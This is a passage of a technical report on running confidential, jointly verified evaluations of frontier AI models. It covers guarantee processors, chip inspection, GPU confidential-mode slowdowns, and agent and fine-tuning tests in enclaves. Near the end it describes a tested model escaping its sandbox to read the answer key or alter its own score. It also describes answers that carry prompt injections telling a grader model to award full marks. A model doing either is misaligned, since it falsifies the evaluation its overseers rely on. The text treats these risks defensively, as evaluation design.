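*Caliptra* is a smaller block that chip companies can build into their own processors, GPUs and storage drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that anyone may contribute, but the founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. All four founders are American, so a Chinese company could read the design and propose changes but could not block changes it opposed.

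At start-up, Caliptra establishes the chip's identity and measures its firmware. Outsiders can read the code that does the measuring, which partly addresses the worry that malicious firmware could report an honest version's hash. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes a later version that adds key management and cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

Microsoft (2025) lists Caliptra as part of its server security architecture. According to CHIPS Alliance, the programme for an industry summit in October 2026 listed speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA for sessions on Caliptra and a related project. But a company's support for Caliptra doesn't show that a particular chip contains it. Anyone planning an evaluation should ask the vendor whether the exact chip model includes Caliptra and whether Caliptra signs the attestation report. Even if both are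 true, the vendor still certifies the signing key, and the rest of the chip's design remains closed.

### A guarantee processor around an ordinary GPU

The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, avoids having to open up the GPU. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two added parts. A *guarantee processor*, small and open enough for both sides to audit, controls what enters and leaves the GPU. A *secure enclosure* surrounds the GPU and the processor, and reveals or responds to tampering.

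In a double-blind evaluation, the guarantee processor would replace the enclave in the protocol. The developer and the evaluator would encrypt their files with the processor's public key, which they would have recorded when they inspected it. While the GPU ran the approved program, the guarantee processor would block all traffic that the plan doesn't allow. It would also repeat a random selection of the GPU's calculations and compare the results.

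A backdoor in the GPU would then have no connection of its own for sending out the weights. It could still hide a little information in the model's answers, so the limits on what leaves the enclosure would matter as much as before. It could also falsify a few calculations and escape detection if the guarantee processor didn't repeat them.

The most promising place for the guarantee processor is the network card, which already handles a server's outside traffic and can be swapped for another manufacturer's. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its ordinary server connection would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of its computing power, compared with about 3% for the fast links between GPUs and about 11% for traffic to the GPU's own memory. An enclosure around the whole server would make the last two kinds of encryption unnecessary, because that traffic would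 never leave the enclosure.

The drawback of a large enclosure is that nobody can repair a part without opening it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would fail about once in eight months, which is tolerable for an evaluation that takes a few days.

The enclosure is the least mature part. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each GPU without leaving a hole for a probe. Designers could pass the air through metal foam that blocks any straight path inside, or keep the coolant in a closed loop and transfer the heat at the wall. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for tamper-resistant security modules, and they think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying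 Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop with hardware-security researchers, also lists protection against state-level tampering as an open problem.

Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They expect a tamper-evident enclosure to take 2 to 10 person-years and an open guarantee processor 10 to 40. Much of the remaining work is software for recording and classifying training runs, and an evaluation wouldn't need most of that software.

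If the parts are easy to add to existing machines, deployment could take two to four years. If chip companies have to build them in, Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years before the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI development. An evaluation needs only one machine, so it would not have to wait for displacement, which accounts for 2.7 to 3.9 of those years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that prototype quantities would be enough for internationally verifiable evaluations.

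### Inspecting the hardware together

An open design is of little use if the factory builds something else. For a treaty covering many chips, Aarne and Petrie want observers from each bloc in every factory, random assignment of finished chips to different testing laboratories, and detailed tests on about one device in 1,000. Two states preparing a single evaluation could use a smaller version:

1. *Fix the design.* The vendor gives both sides a hash of the design files before anyone knows which chips they will test.
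2. *Buy a batch.* Inspectors from both states seal the chips at the factory and escort them to a shared site.
3. *Create the keys.* Both sides take part in a key ceremony for every chip in the batch.
4. *Draw lots.* Each side chooses a secret number, exchanges hashes of the numbers, and then reveals its own. With 60 chips and the numbers 17 and 52, the sum is 69, which wraps around to 9, so they keep chip 9. Neither side can steer the draw, because each has committed to its number before seeing the other's.
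5. *Test the other chips.* Engineers feed them unexpected inputs and try to break into any enclosure to see whether it responds.
6. *Photograph the circuits.* A laboratory removes the layers one by one, photographs each with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the design.
7. *Guard the chosen chip.* Both sides install it, seal the machine, and keep it under joint custody until the evaluation ends.

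A key ceremony is a recorded procedure in which several parties create a key together. Here, each side enters a long, secret random number into the chip, which hashes the two numbers together to make its private key. Both sides then record and sign the public key. Each side would need the other's number to work out the private key, and the vendor has neither number.

If the sides hold the ceremony before the draw, they can test the ceremony too. For each chip they are going to destroy, they disclose both numbers and compute the public key the chip should have. If the chip had instead used a key known to the vendor, its public key would not match the computed one.

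Current attestation keys come from the vendor, so this ceremony needs new hardware. Caliptra already supports a simpler version, in which the owner adds a random number after delivery and the chip mixes it into one of its keys. Someone who copied the original secret at the factory would then lack part of what they need to derive that key.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state publish its own table of public keys after the ceremony, so that third parties can compare the tables and notice any differences.

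### How many chips to inspect

If a share $f$ of a large batch is altered, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen chips include at least one altered chip is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 5% of the chips have been altered, a random sample of 59 inspected chips has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or about 95%, of including at least one altered chip. The costs below cover only the chips destroyed by inspection, at the $30,000 per GPU that Baker and colleagues use.

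| Share of chips altered | Inspections for a 95% chance of including one | Cost of the destroyed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $1.8 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

These figures hold only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip. If it recognises only half of them, it needs about twice as many inspections. If it can't detect a particular kind of alteration, no number of inspections will reveal it.

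Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspecting one device in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of catching an attacker who had altered 1,000 devices. If the attacker alters only one, which may be enough to steal a model, the chance falls to 0.1%.

The random draw protects an evaluation better than these odds suggest, because the attacker also has to get the altered chip into the machine. Suppose the two sides buy 60 chips, randomly pick one for the machine, and send the other 59 to a laboratory for destructive inspection. If the vendor altered two or more, at least one goes to the laboratory. The vendor's best strategy is therefore to alter only one, which has a 1-in-60 (1.7%) chance of ending up in the machine. This works only if the vendor can't influence the draw and nobody can swap the chip afterwards.

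A server with eight GPUs is harder to protect. If the two sides destroy 59 GPUs and keep eight, a single altered GPU has a 12% chance of being among the eight. To reduce this to 1.7%, they would have to buy 480 GPUs and destroy 472, at a cost of about $14 million. They would also have to do the same with the main processors. This is a strong argument for the flexHEG approach, in which the sides focus their inspections on a cheap guarantee processor and treat the GPU as untrusted.

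### What imaging can detect

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. The best public test of using imaging to find such changes is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023). One team created 40 small differences between four real chips and their design files, and the other tried to find them by comparing electron-microscope images of the chips with the files. It found 37, missing none on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips and three on the newest, a 28-nanometre chip. The method raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit elements, few enough for people to check by hand.

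The H100 is much newer, with far smaller features and 80 billion transistors, so these results are weak evidence about whether a GPU can be inspected. They are more encouraging for a guarantee processor. If it only has to check signatures, release keys and pass on small results, it could use 40-nanometre or older technology, where the team found every change.

Ordinary optical inspection can miss alterations that don't change a chip's visible layout. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed that a factory could weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design in this way, by changing only the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Other researchers later made such changes visible with an electron microscope, so inspectors should plan to use one.

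The comparison in the 2023 test also started from the exact layout sent to the factory. An open project publishes a more abstract description of the logic, written in a hardware design language. Software then converts this description into a layout. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to such a description as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, the inspectors need the factory's layout files and have to check the conversion separately.

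Petrie and Aarne suggest that programmable chips might be easier to inspect because their structure is more uniform. The parties could also load one of many equivalent configurations after manufacture, which would make it harder for a factory to know where to place a trojan.

### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip an identity based on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody chose. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the manufacturing differences make most cells settle the same way every time. The chip corrects the few that vary and turns the pattern into a key.

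The chip doesn't have to store this key, so an attacker who scans the chip while it is switched off finds no key to copy. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, uses a PUF to give its version of Caliptra a unique identity.

A factory that can read a PUF's start-up pattern can calculate the key and keep a copy, so the design has to block that reading and the inspectors have to confirm that it does. The key is also present inside the chip whenever the chip uses it, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could then read it with tiny probes or a laser.

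A physically unclonable function (PUF) can also be cloned, despite its name. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) read the pattern from one chip's memory cells and used a focused ion beam to alter a second chip until it produced the same pattern. States have the expensive laboratories this requires.

PUFs may be more useful in the enclosure than in the chip. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) built a cover containing a fine mesh of electrodes and derived a key from its electrical properties. Drilling through the cover changes those properties and destroys the key, even if the power is off. They measured 115 covers and tested the design against physical attacks. In an evaluation, this key could encrypt the guarantee processor's own secrets, so opening the enclosure would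 make them unreadable. But Petrie and Aarne note that deriving such a key may take seconds, so the enclosure also needs sensors that react within milliseconds to an attack on a running machine.

### The objection from secrecy

Chip companies have reason to resist open designs and joint inspection. The layout files that inspectors need are among a vendor's most valuable secrets, and a rival state could use them to improve its own chips. Inspectors would also learn a design's weaknesses, which could help them attack other machines of the same kind.

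The usual reply to the first concern is that only the guarantee processor has to be open. Petrie and Aarne's design treats the GPU as a black box, so its maker has to share much less. If the states insist on inspecting the GPU too, a laboratory could compare photographs of the chip with its design files on an isolated computer, report only the mismatches, and then destroy the drives. Photographing the chip reveals less than handing over the design files, because any state can already buy a GPU and photograph it.

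Aarne and Petrie answer the second concern by pointing out that the most dangerous attackers are the participating states, which would know how the system works anyway. Publishing the details mainly helps independent researchers find mistakes. This argument is persuasive for logic and firmware, which can be secure even if everyone knows the design, but less so for enclosures, whose makers rely partly on secrecy because physical attacks are often easier than physical defence. The two states could therefore publish the guarantee processor's design and share the enclosure's design only with each other's engineers.

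## Sizing the hardware and estimating the slowdown

An evaluation planned for the next year or two will have to run on GPUs that are already on sale. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, confidential mode usually slows a well-configured server by 1% to 8%, but it can slow a badly configured one by a third or more. A model with 1 terabyte of weights fits on a server with eight B200 GPUs, and producing 10,000 long answers would take roughly half a day.

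### Where the time goes

Confidential mode hardly slows arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured a large matrix multiplication on a B300 GPU at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes instead from three kinds of traffic.

*Copies between the processor and the GPU.* Normally, the GPU fetches data directly from main memory, but in confidential mode the data must pass, encrypted, through the staging buffer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large copies to one GPU, compared with 52 without protection. Extra processor threads didn't help, because only about one core's worth of encryption runs at a time for each GPU.

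A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and the CPU sends a command to launch each one. In confidential mode, each launch takes about 12 microseconds longer.

On Blackwell, confidential mode makes large transfers between GPUs that share a model 10% to 18% slower and raises the delay of a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to encryption. But Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found almost the same added delay on Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt these links. They suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware does extra work to set up each exchange.

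On Blackwell, the switch chip that connects the GPUs also can no longer add up their partial results in confidential mode. It handles only encrypted data in that mode, so the GPUs have to do the adding.

### CUDA graphs and the probe

Generating one token can take hundreds of kernel launches. A CUDA graph records a fixed sequence of launches once, so the CPU can start the whole sequence with a single command.

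To measure the effect, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program, or probe, that imitates one step of token generation. It runs five multiplications in each of 36 layers and one more at the end, for a total of 181 launches.

| How the probe launches its kernels | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.4 |
| As one CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

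The paper concludes that the added time per step equals the number of launches multiplied by about 12 microseconds. For 181 launches, that comes to 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured gap is 3.7 milliseconds. The paper doesn't explain the other 1.5 milliseconds. It calls 12 microseconds "a floor" and reports about 31 microseconds per launch when eight GPUs work as a group, but the probe used only one GPU.

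The measured gap works out to 20.5 microseconds per launch. Verma and Drean found a similar gap of 18.6 microseconds on a B300, where a launch took 7.4 microseconds in normal mode and 26 in confidential mode. Confidential mode probably adds more time per launch in a realistic sequence than in the test that produced the figure of 12 microseconds, so a planner should assume about 20.

Real inference engines, the programs that run a model and schedule its requests, rarely fit a whole step into one graph. The popular engine vLLM splits the graph at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to each other), which leaves about 185 launches per step. For a model with 9 billion weights, Asad and Grunseid's formula predicts an added 2.2 milliseconds per step, and they measured 2.28. They treat the match as confirmation, but it may be partly luck, because the same formula fell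 well short on their own probe.

Yin and Wang give a different explanation for vLLM's losses. They profiled a model with 27 billion weights on a B300, ruled out launches as the cause, and traced almost all of the slowdown to six small copies per step. Each copy took 1.4 milliseconds in confidential mode, compared with 0.03 normally. The two teams used different GPUs and models, so each may be right about its own setup. Both explanations are reasons to use an engine that communicates with the GPU less often.

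Waiting for finished tokens can slow the engine just as much. An engine normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, this copy makes the engine's scheduler wait, so the GPU sits idle. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a model with 8 billion weights answering 64 requests at once fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Moving the copy to a separate thread lets the scheduler continue. With this change and a few others, a model with 72 billion weights slowed by less than 1% in most tests.

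Developers who can't modify their engine may be able to change one setting instead. Yin and Wang configured vLLM to stop overlapping these copies with other work, and recovered 57% of the lost speed. The developer and the evaluator should agree on the engine and its settings before they build the enclave image, because changing either can change the measurement.

### How much speed different teams lost

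Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on a server with eight B200s, using the same disks and GPUs. Between runs, they changed only the GPUs' confidential mode and the virtual machine's protection. They restarted the machine each time because leftover state had once made a 2% loss look like 16%.

Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights but uses only 6 billion for each token. The model lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight when handling 32 requests at once, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the speed of all eight, so the second four added little for this model. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13% with 16-bit numbers and by more with 8-bit numbers.

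Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in low slowdown figures. The table compares their results with those of other teams, including results from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and Wang, Waqas and Smith's *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). An "adapted" engine has been changed to suit confidential mode.

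| Source | Interest | Test | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential-computing company | 229 billion weights, four or eight B200s, adapted engine | 1.5% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | As above | 8 billion weights, one B200, unadapted engine | 34% to 39% |
| NVIDIA | Chip vendor | 397 billion weights, B300 server, adapted engine | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Confidential-computing company | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s, unadapted engine | 30% to 48% |
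| Yin and Wang | Confidential-computing company | Several models under heavy load, one B300, unadapted engine | 13% to 28% |
| Wang and colleagues | Staff at Mozilla | 7 and 30 billion weights, one H100 | 15% and 17% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | University researchers | Llama 2, one H100 | 4% to 8% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference in speed by the slower, confidential speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, as in the other rows.

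The low figures for adapted engines are believable. NVIDIA obtained similar results with a larger model, and two companies that sell confidential computing published much worse results for unadapted engines. However, the teams in the table with no product to sell tested only the older H100, so they haven't confirmed the low figures on Blackwell.

The slowdown also depends on the type of test. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its speed when its answers were 256 tokens long but only 1.1% at 2,048 tokens. Reading a prompt requires large exchanges between GPUs, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. A multiple-choice test may therefore slow down by a larger percentage than a reasoning test, though it will still finish much sooner.

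With an unadapted engine, the loss shrinks as the server handles more requests at once, because the fixed overhead is spread over more work. An adapted engine on several GPUs avoids most of that overhead, and its loss can grow slightly with load. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the loss was too small to measure at up to eight simultaneous requests and reached about 5% at 64 or more.

Some techniques that normally save time can increase the slowdown from confidential mode. In speculative decoding, the engine predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, which requires more communication between processor and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding roughly tripled the added delay per token on a single Blackwell GPU, to about 70%. Anyone who plans to use it should time the model with and without it in confidential mode.

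### Older GPUs and processors without a GPU

On Hopper, the main limit at first was memory rather than speed. The standard confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, so Gu and colleagues tested only one of the eight H100s in their server. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold fewer than 40 billion weights at two bytes each.

NVIDIA later released a mode that assigns all eight GPUs to one virtual machine, and it lists CUDA 12.8 as the first version with general support for this mode. According to NVIDIA, the virtual machine must receive all eight GPUs and all four switch chips. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is still too little for the largest models.

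Running a model in an enclave on the CPU alone avoids slow copies to a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs and found that the enclave reduced throughput by less than 10% on a single CPU. With two CPUs, the loss rose to between 12% and 24%, partly because the link between them is encrypted and partly because the enclave software placed data in the wrong CPU's memory. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both CPUs and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, the researchers' limit for comfortable reading. CPUs are therefore practical for small models and short tests, but a large model would be slow on them even without an enclave.

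### A worked example: one terabyte of weights

Suppose a developer's model has 1 terabyte of weights and the evaluator wants 10,000 long answers. The GPUs need enough memory for the weights and a cache of intermediate results for every token in progress.

Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200. Confidential mode reserves only 0.7 gigabytes of that. Yin and Wang's B300s had about 287 gigabytes each.

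| GPUs | Total memory | Left after loading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | Too small |
| Four B200s | 732 GB | Too small |
| Eight B200s | 1,464 GB | 464 GB |
| Four B300s | 1,147 GB | 147 GB |
| Eight B300s | 2,294 GB | 1,294 GB |

Cache size depends on the model. vLLM's *SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX* describes a standard speed test for reasoning models with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and answers of about 8,000. If each token needs 0.1 megabytes of cache, generating 128 such answers at once takes about 115 gigabytes. Eight B200s have plenty of room for this. Four B300s could barely fit it, and using fewer GPUs reduces the traffic between them, but a model that needs more cache per token would have to answer fewer questions at a time.

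NVIDIA now says that its B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs, which removes the one-GPU limit in its notes from August 2025. But Yin and Wang found that on the B300, the host's software divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and controls the routes between them. The attestation report doesn't cover this software, so developers who distrust the host can't use the report to verify it. Encryption should still protect the contents of messages between GPUs.

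Each of the eight B200s receives 125 gigabytes of weights. Loading all eight in parallel at 10 gigabytes per second each takes 12.5 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds at the unprotected rate of 52 gigabytes per second. Another of Asad and Grunseid's measurements was only 3.5 gigabytes per second, at which loading would take 36 seconds.

In practice, the loading software matters much more. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 63-gigabyte model with vLLM's default method, but only 8.4 seconds with one they had tuned for confidential mode. At the default rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 75 minutes to load. Copying them to the machine beforehand takes at least 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection.

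Main memory can also be an obstacle, because the virtual machine needs more than a terabyte of it if the two sides keep all working files in memory to avoid the unencrypted disk. NVIDIA (2025) warns that with older versions of QEMU, a common program for running virtual machines, the host needs twice as much memory as it allocates to them. Upgrading QEMU avoids this and is cheaper than buying the extra memory.

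**Generating the answers.** At 8,000 tokens each, 10,000 answers total 80 million tokens. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, MiniMax-M2.7 produced about 6,000 tokens per second while handling 128 requests at once. A model with a terabyte of weights will be slower, so the table assumes 2,000 tokens per second without protection.

| Configuration | Speed lost | Time for 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 11.1 hours |
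| Adapted engine, as in Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU test | 3% | 11.5 hours |
| Adapted engine, worst case in NVIDIA's tests | 7.5% | 12.0 hours |
| Unadapted engine | 30% to 40% | 15.9 to 18.5 hours |

The assumed speed is the weakest part of this estimate. If the model produced only 1,000 tokens per second, every time in the table would double. The two sides can improve the estimate by timing an open model of similar size and design on the same server, using the agreed engine with confidential mode on. Booking the server for 24 hours would cover the slowest case in the table, but not a restart after a crash late in the run.

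The protocol can slow the test far more than encryption does. Alder and Birch agreed to reset the inference code after every question, which prevents it from answering many questions at once. MiniMax-M2.7 produced 173 tokens per second with a single request. At that rate, 80 million tokens would take 5.4 days, compared with under four hours with 128 simultaneous requests.

Alder and Birch could accept this, because 200 answers of the same length would take about two and a half hours, plus restarts. For 10,000 questions, they could run several isolated copies of the model on separate servers, or let the code process questions in groups and accept a greater risk of leaks. If they keep the strict rule, they should leave the weights in GPU memory between questions, because reloading them 10,000 times would add about 35 hours even at 12.5 seconds per load.

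### Timers and profilers that don't work

Engineers can't rely on some of their usual tools to find out why an enclave is slow. NVIDIA says CUDA's event timer is inaccurate in confidential mode and advises against using it. In tests by Asad and Grunseid, the timer sometimes returned a negative duration. NVIDIA also blocks Nsight Systems, its main performance profiler, from examining the GPU. Asad and Grunseid explain that both restrictions are deliberate, because precise timings could expose a side channel and a profiler could reveal protected memory.

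A broken timer can also slow the model. Some engines try several versions of a kernel at start-up, time each one and keep the fastest. With false timings, they may keep a slow one. Adapted engines use a different clock inside the GPU, the global timer.

For planning, it is enough to time a few hundred harmless questions with an ordinary clock and divide the number of tokens by the elapsed time. Engineers who need more detail can profile the engine on the same hardware with confidential mode off, but this won't show the delays that confidential mode causes. Asad and Grunseid traced some of those delays by putting the GPU in a debugging mode. An evaluator should allow debugging mode only in trials with dummy weights and questions.

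### Several machines, start-up and very long prompts

None of the Blackwell studies measured a model spread over several machines. Normally, a network card can read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA does not support this in confidential mode. Data moving between machines has to go from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to the second processor, and then to the second GPU. Each copy between a processor and a GPU is limited to about 10 gigabytes per second, compared with the 510 gigabytes per second that Yin and Wang measured between two GPUs inside one protected group. The slowdown is likely to be large for any model whose GPUs exchange data at every layer, so developers should fit the model on one server if they can. A server with eight B300s has room for about 2 terabytes of weights.

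*Start-up time* is a smaller gap in the evidence. Asad and Grunseid didn't time attestation or the launch of the virtual machine. NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once and adds no delay to individual requests, but doesn't say how long it takes. Yin and Wang found that activating a group of GPUs took 10 to 20 seconds. Even several minutes would matter little in a 12-hour test, but a plan that starts a new enclave for every question should include a measured start-up time.

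The slowdown on *very long prompts* is also uncertain. Asad and Grunseid's longest prompt had about 32,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable slowdown with their recommended settings, but it slowed by 14.5% in another test with short answers and some optimisations switched off. Neither result reliably predicts the slowdown on a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens, such as one containing a large codebase.

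If the cache for such a prompt does not fit in GPU memory, the engine has to move parts of it to main memory and back through the slow encrypted path. When Yin and Wang forced this with a small model, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Changing vLLM's scheduling setting brought it down to 413. Before a test with very long prompts, the two sides should therefore calculate the cache size, then either provide enough GPU memory or run fewer questions at once.

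## Running fine-tuning, agent and white-box tests inside an enclave

The time estimates so far assume that the model answers each question on a fixed list once. Such a test usually understates what a model can do. To find the upper limit of a dangerous ability, evaluators need to bring out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. Each form of elicitation adds something to the enclave and creates another way for secrets to leak.

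### How much fixed questions miss

Tools alone can change a score considerably. Hyperstack, a cloud company, lists 2026 scores for three models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. With tools, GLM-5.2 rose from 40.5% to 54.7%, GPT-5.5 from 41.4% to 52.2%, and Opus 4.8 from 49.8% to 57.9%. On Birch's 200-question test, a gain of 14 percentage points would be 28 more correct answers, enough to lift a model from 100 correct answers past the threshold of 120.

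Repeated attempts raise the chance of success too. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of solving it at least once in 20. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked needs only one success. Refusals also hide ability. A model that declines every question about computer attacks scores zero, even if it knows the answers and a cleverer prompt would get them.

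*Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited those abilities. Alder and Birch's plan and the signed result should both state the number of attempts, the tools, any fine-tuning and the hours of staff effort. Without these details, "not reached" may mean only that the testers put too little effort into eliciting the ability.

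*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access and information, and little time. These limits often keep them from testing a model thoroughly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. An enclave can help with access, because the developer can permit deeper tests without handing over the weights, but it doesn't give the evaluator more time.

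| Test | What must enter the enclave | New leak | Rule that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompting | A program that writes and revises prompts | Thousands of answers, which could help the evaluator copy the model | Keep the answers inside and cap the attempts |
| Version without refusals | A second set of weights | Theft of a more dangerous model | Commit to it separately and erase it after the test |
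| Fine-tuning | Training examples and training code | Gradients, logs and new weights | Release only the final score and destroy the rest |
| Tools and agents | A sandbox, software packages and machines to attack | Network requests, or an escape from the sandbox | No live network, and a separate virtual machine |
| Automatic grading | A second model and its instructions | Written comments that quote the answers | Allow only fixed labels |
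| White-box tests | Code that reads or changes the model's internal activity | Activations and gradients, which carry information about the weights | Analyse them inside and export only agreed summaries |

A human expert normally reads a failed answer and rewrites the prompt, but for that the model's answers would have to leave the enclave. Birch's experts could instead develop their prompts on an open model, then bring a program into the enclave that tries them all and keeps the best result. This loses some of the benefit of the experts' skill, because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

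To test a version without refusals, Birch also needs evidence that the version's weights come from the committed model. Comparing weight samples, as described earlier, could provide that evidence. If Alder has no such version, Birch can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a program gives the model worked examples, measures its errors and calculates gradients, which indicate how much and in which direction to change each weight. The program then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process.

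The program can change every weight, or it can leave them alone and train an adapter. For a grid of weights $W$, a common kind of adapter adds the product of two thin grids:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter contains 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

The choice between the two methods usually depends on memory. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the training program's running records. A model with 1 terabyte of weights, at two bytes each, has 500 billion weights, so full fine-tuning would need about 8 terabytes. That is more than three servers with eight B300s each can hold, and confidential mode handles traffic between servers badly. At the same 16 bytes per weight, the adapter needs about 32 gigabytes,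 plus working memory, so it can probably be trained on the server that already holds the model. In tests by Verma and Drean, confidential mode slowed adapter training by about 30% and full fine-tuning by about 20%, but staying on one server is worth the extra slowdown.

The new weights combine Alder's secret model with Birch's secret examples, so neither company should keep them. Alder could recover the examples by querying the fine-tuned model, and Birch could read the dimensions of Alder's weight matrices from the adapter. If the examples concern cyberattacks, the machine may also hold a model more dangerous than Alder's original. The plan should require the program to destroy the adapter, the gradients and any saved copies before it releases the result.

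Training logs need their own rule because training programs usually print the error after every step. If each figure has 16 bits, a run of 1,000 steps releases 16,000 bits, while a score from 0 to 200 releases fewer than 8. Birch needs only the final score and one flag that shows whether the error fell.

The signed record should contain the commitment to the original weights and the hashes of the training examples and code, so that readers can connect the score to Alder's model. Birch must also keep its training examples separate from its test questions, or the score will partly measure memorization.

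### Agents and their tools

An agent works through a task in many steps, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. It needs a sandbox with programming tools and, in a hacking test, other simulated computers to attack.

The sandbox should not share a virtual machine with the weights or the grading code. A model being tested for hacking might escape from the sandbox, and it could then read the answer key or change its own score. The evaluator can run the sandbox in a second confidential virtual machine, which needs no GPU, and let only commands and their output pass between the two machines.

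Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could detect a model that altered its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the program that presents tasks and collects answers). The enclave's hash would no longer match, and the machine would stop. This would require additional software that keeps measuring throughout the run, because measurement otherwise stops at start-up.

Agents often install software packages as they work. Birch can download a large collection beforehand, hash it and load it with the test. If Alder wants to inspect the collection, Birch should include many packages that the tasks don't need, since a short list would show what the tasks are about.

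A live internet connection would undo most of the enclave's protection, because Alder's hidden inference code could insert web addresses containing Birch's questions into the agent's commands. At 200 bytes per request, 1,000 requests could leak 200 kilobytes, enough for all 200 of Birch's questions if each is a kilobyte long. A stored copy of selected web pages is enough for many tasks. When a test needs the live internet, Birch can run it separately outside the enclave, using tasks it is willing to retire.

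The machine also can't reset Alder's code after every question in an agent test, because the agent must remember what it has done. The machine can reset the code between tasks instead. The code can then combine information from all the steps of one task, so the limit on what leaves the enclave matters more.

A crash during a long run destroys everything in memory. The program could save encrypted copies of its state to disk, but the host could then restore an old copy and give the agent another attempt at a step it had failed. The program can expose this by recording a number in the public log whenever it saves or restores its state.

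### Grading open-ended answers

A program can grade multiple-choice answers, but a person or another model has to grade an essay or an attack plan. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them by hand. This works only if the developer lets the evaluator see the answers. Otherwise, a second model has to grade them inside the enclave.

Like the AI inspector, the grader should be an open-weight model, and it needs its own memory. In the earlier example with a terabyte of weights, the eight B200s had about 350 gigabytes to spare, so a grader with 100 billion weights at one byte each would fit.

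Prompt injection is a risk here too, because the tested model's answers could contain instructions to the grader to give full marks. The harness can label each answer as material to assess and accept only "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure" from the grader. Birch should also measure the grader's accuracy beforehand on human-graded answers, including some designed to manipulate it.

### White-box tests

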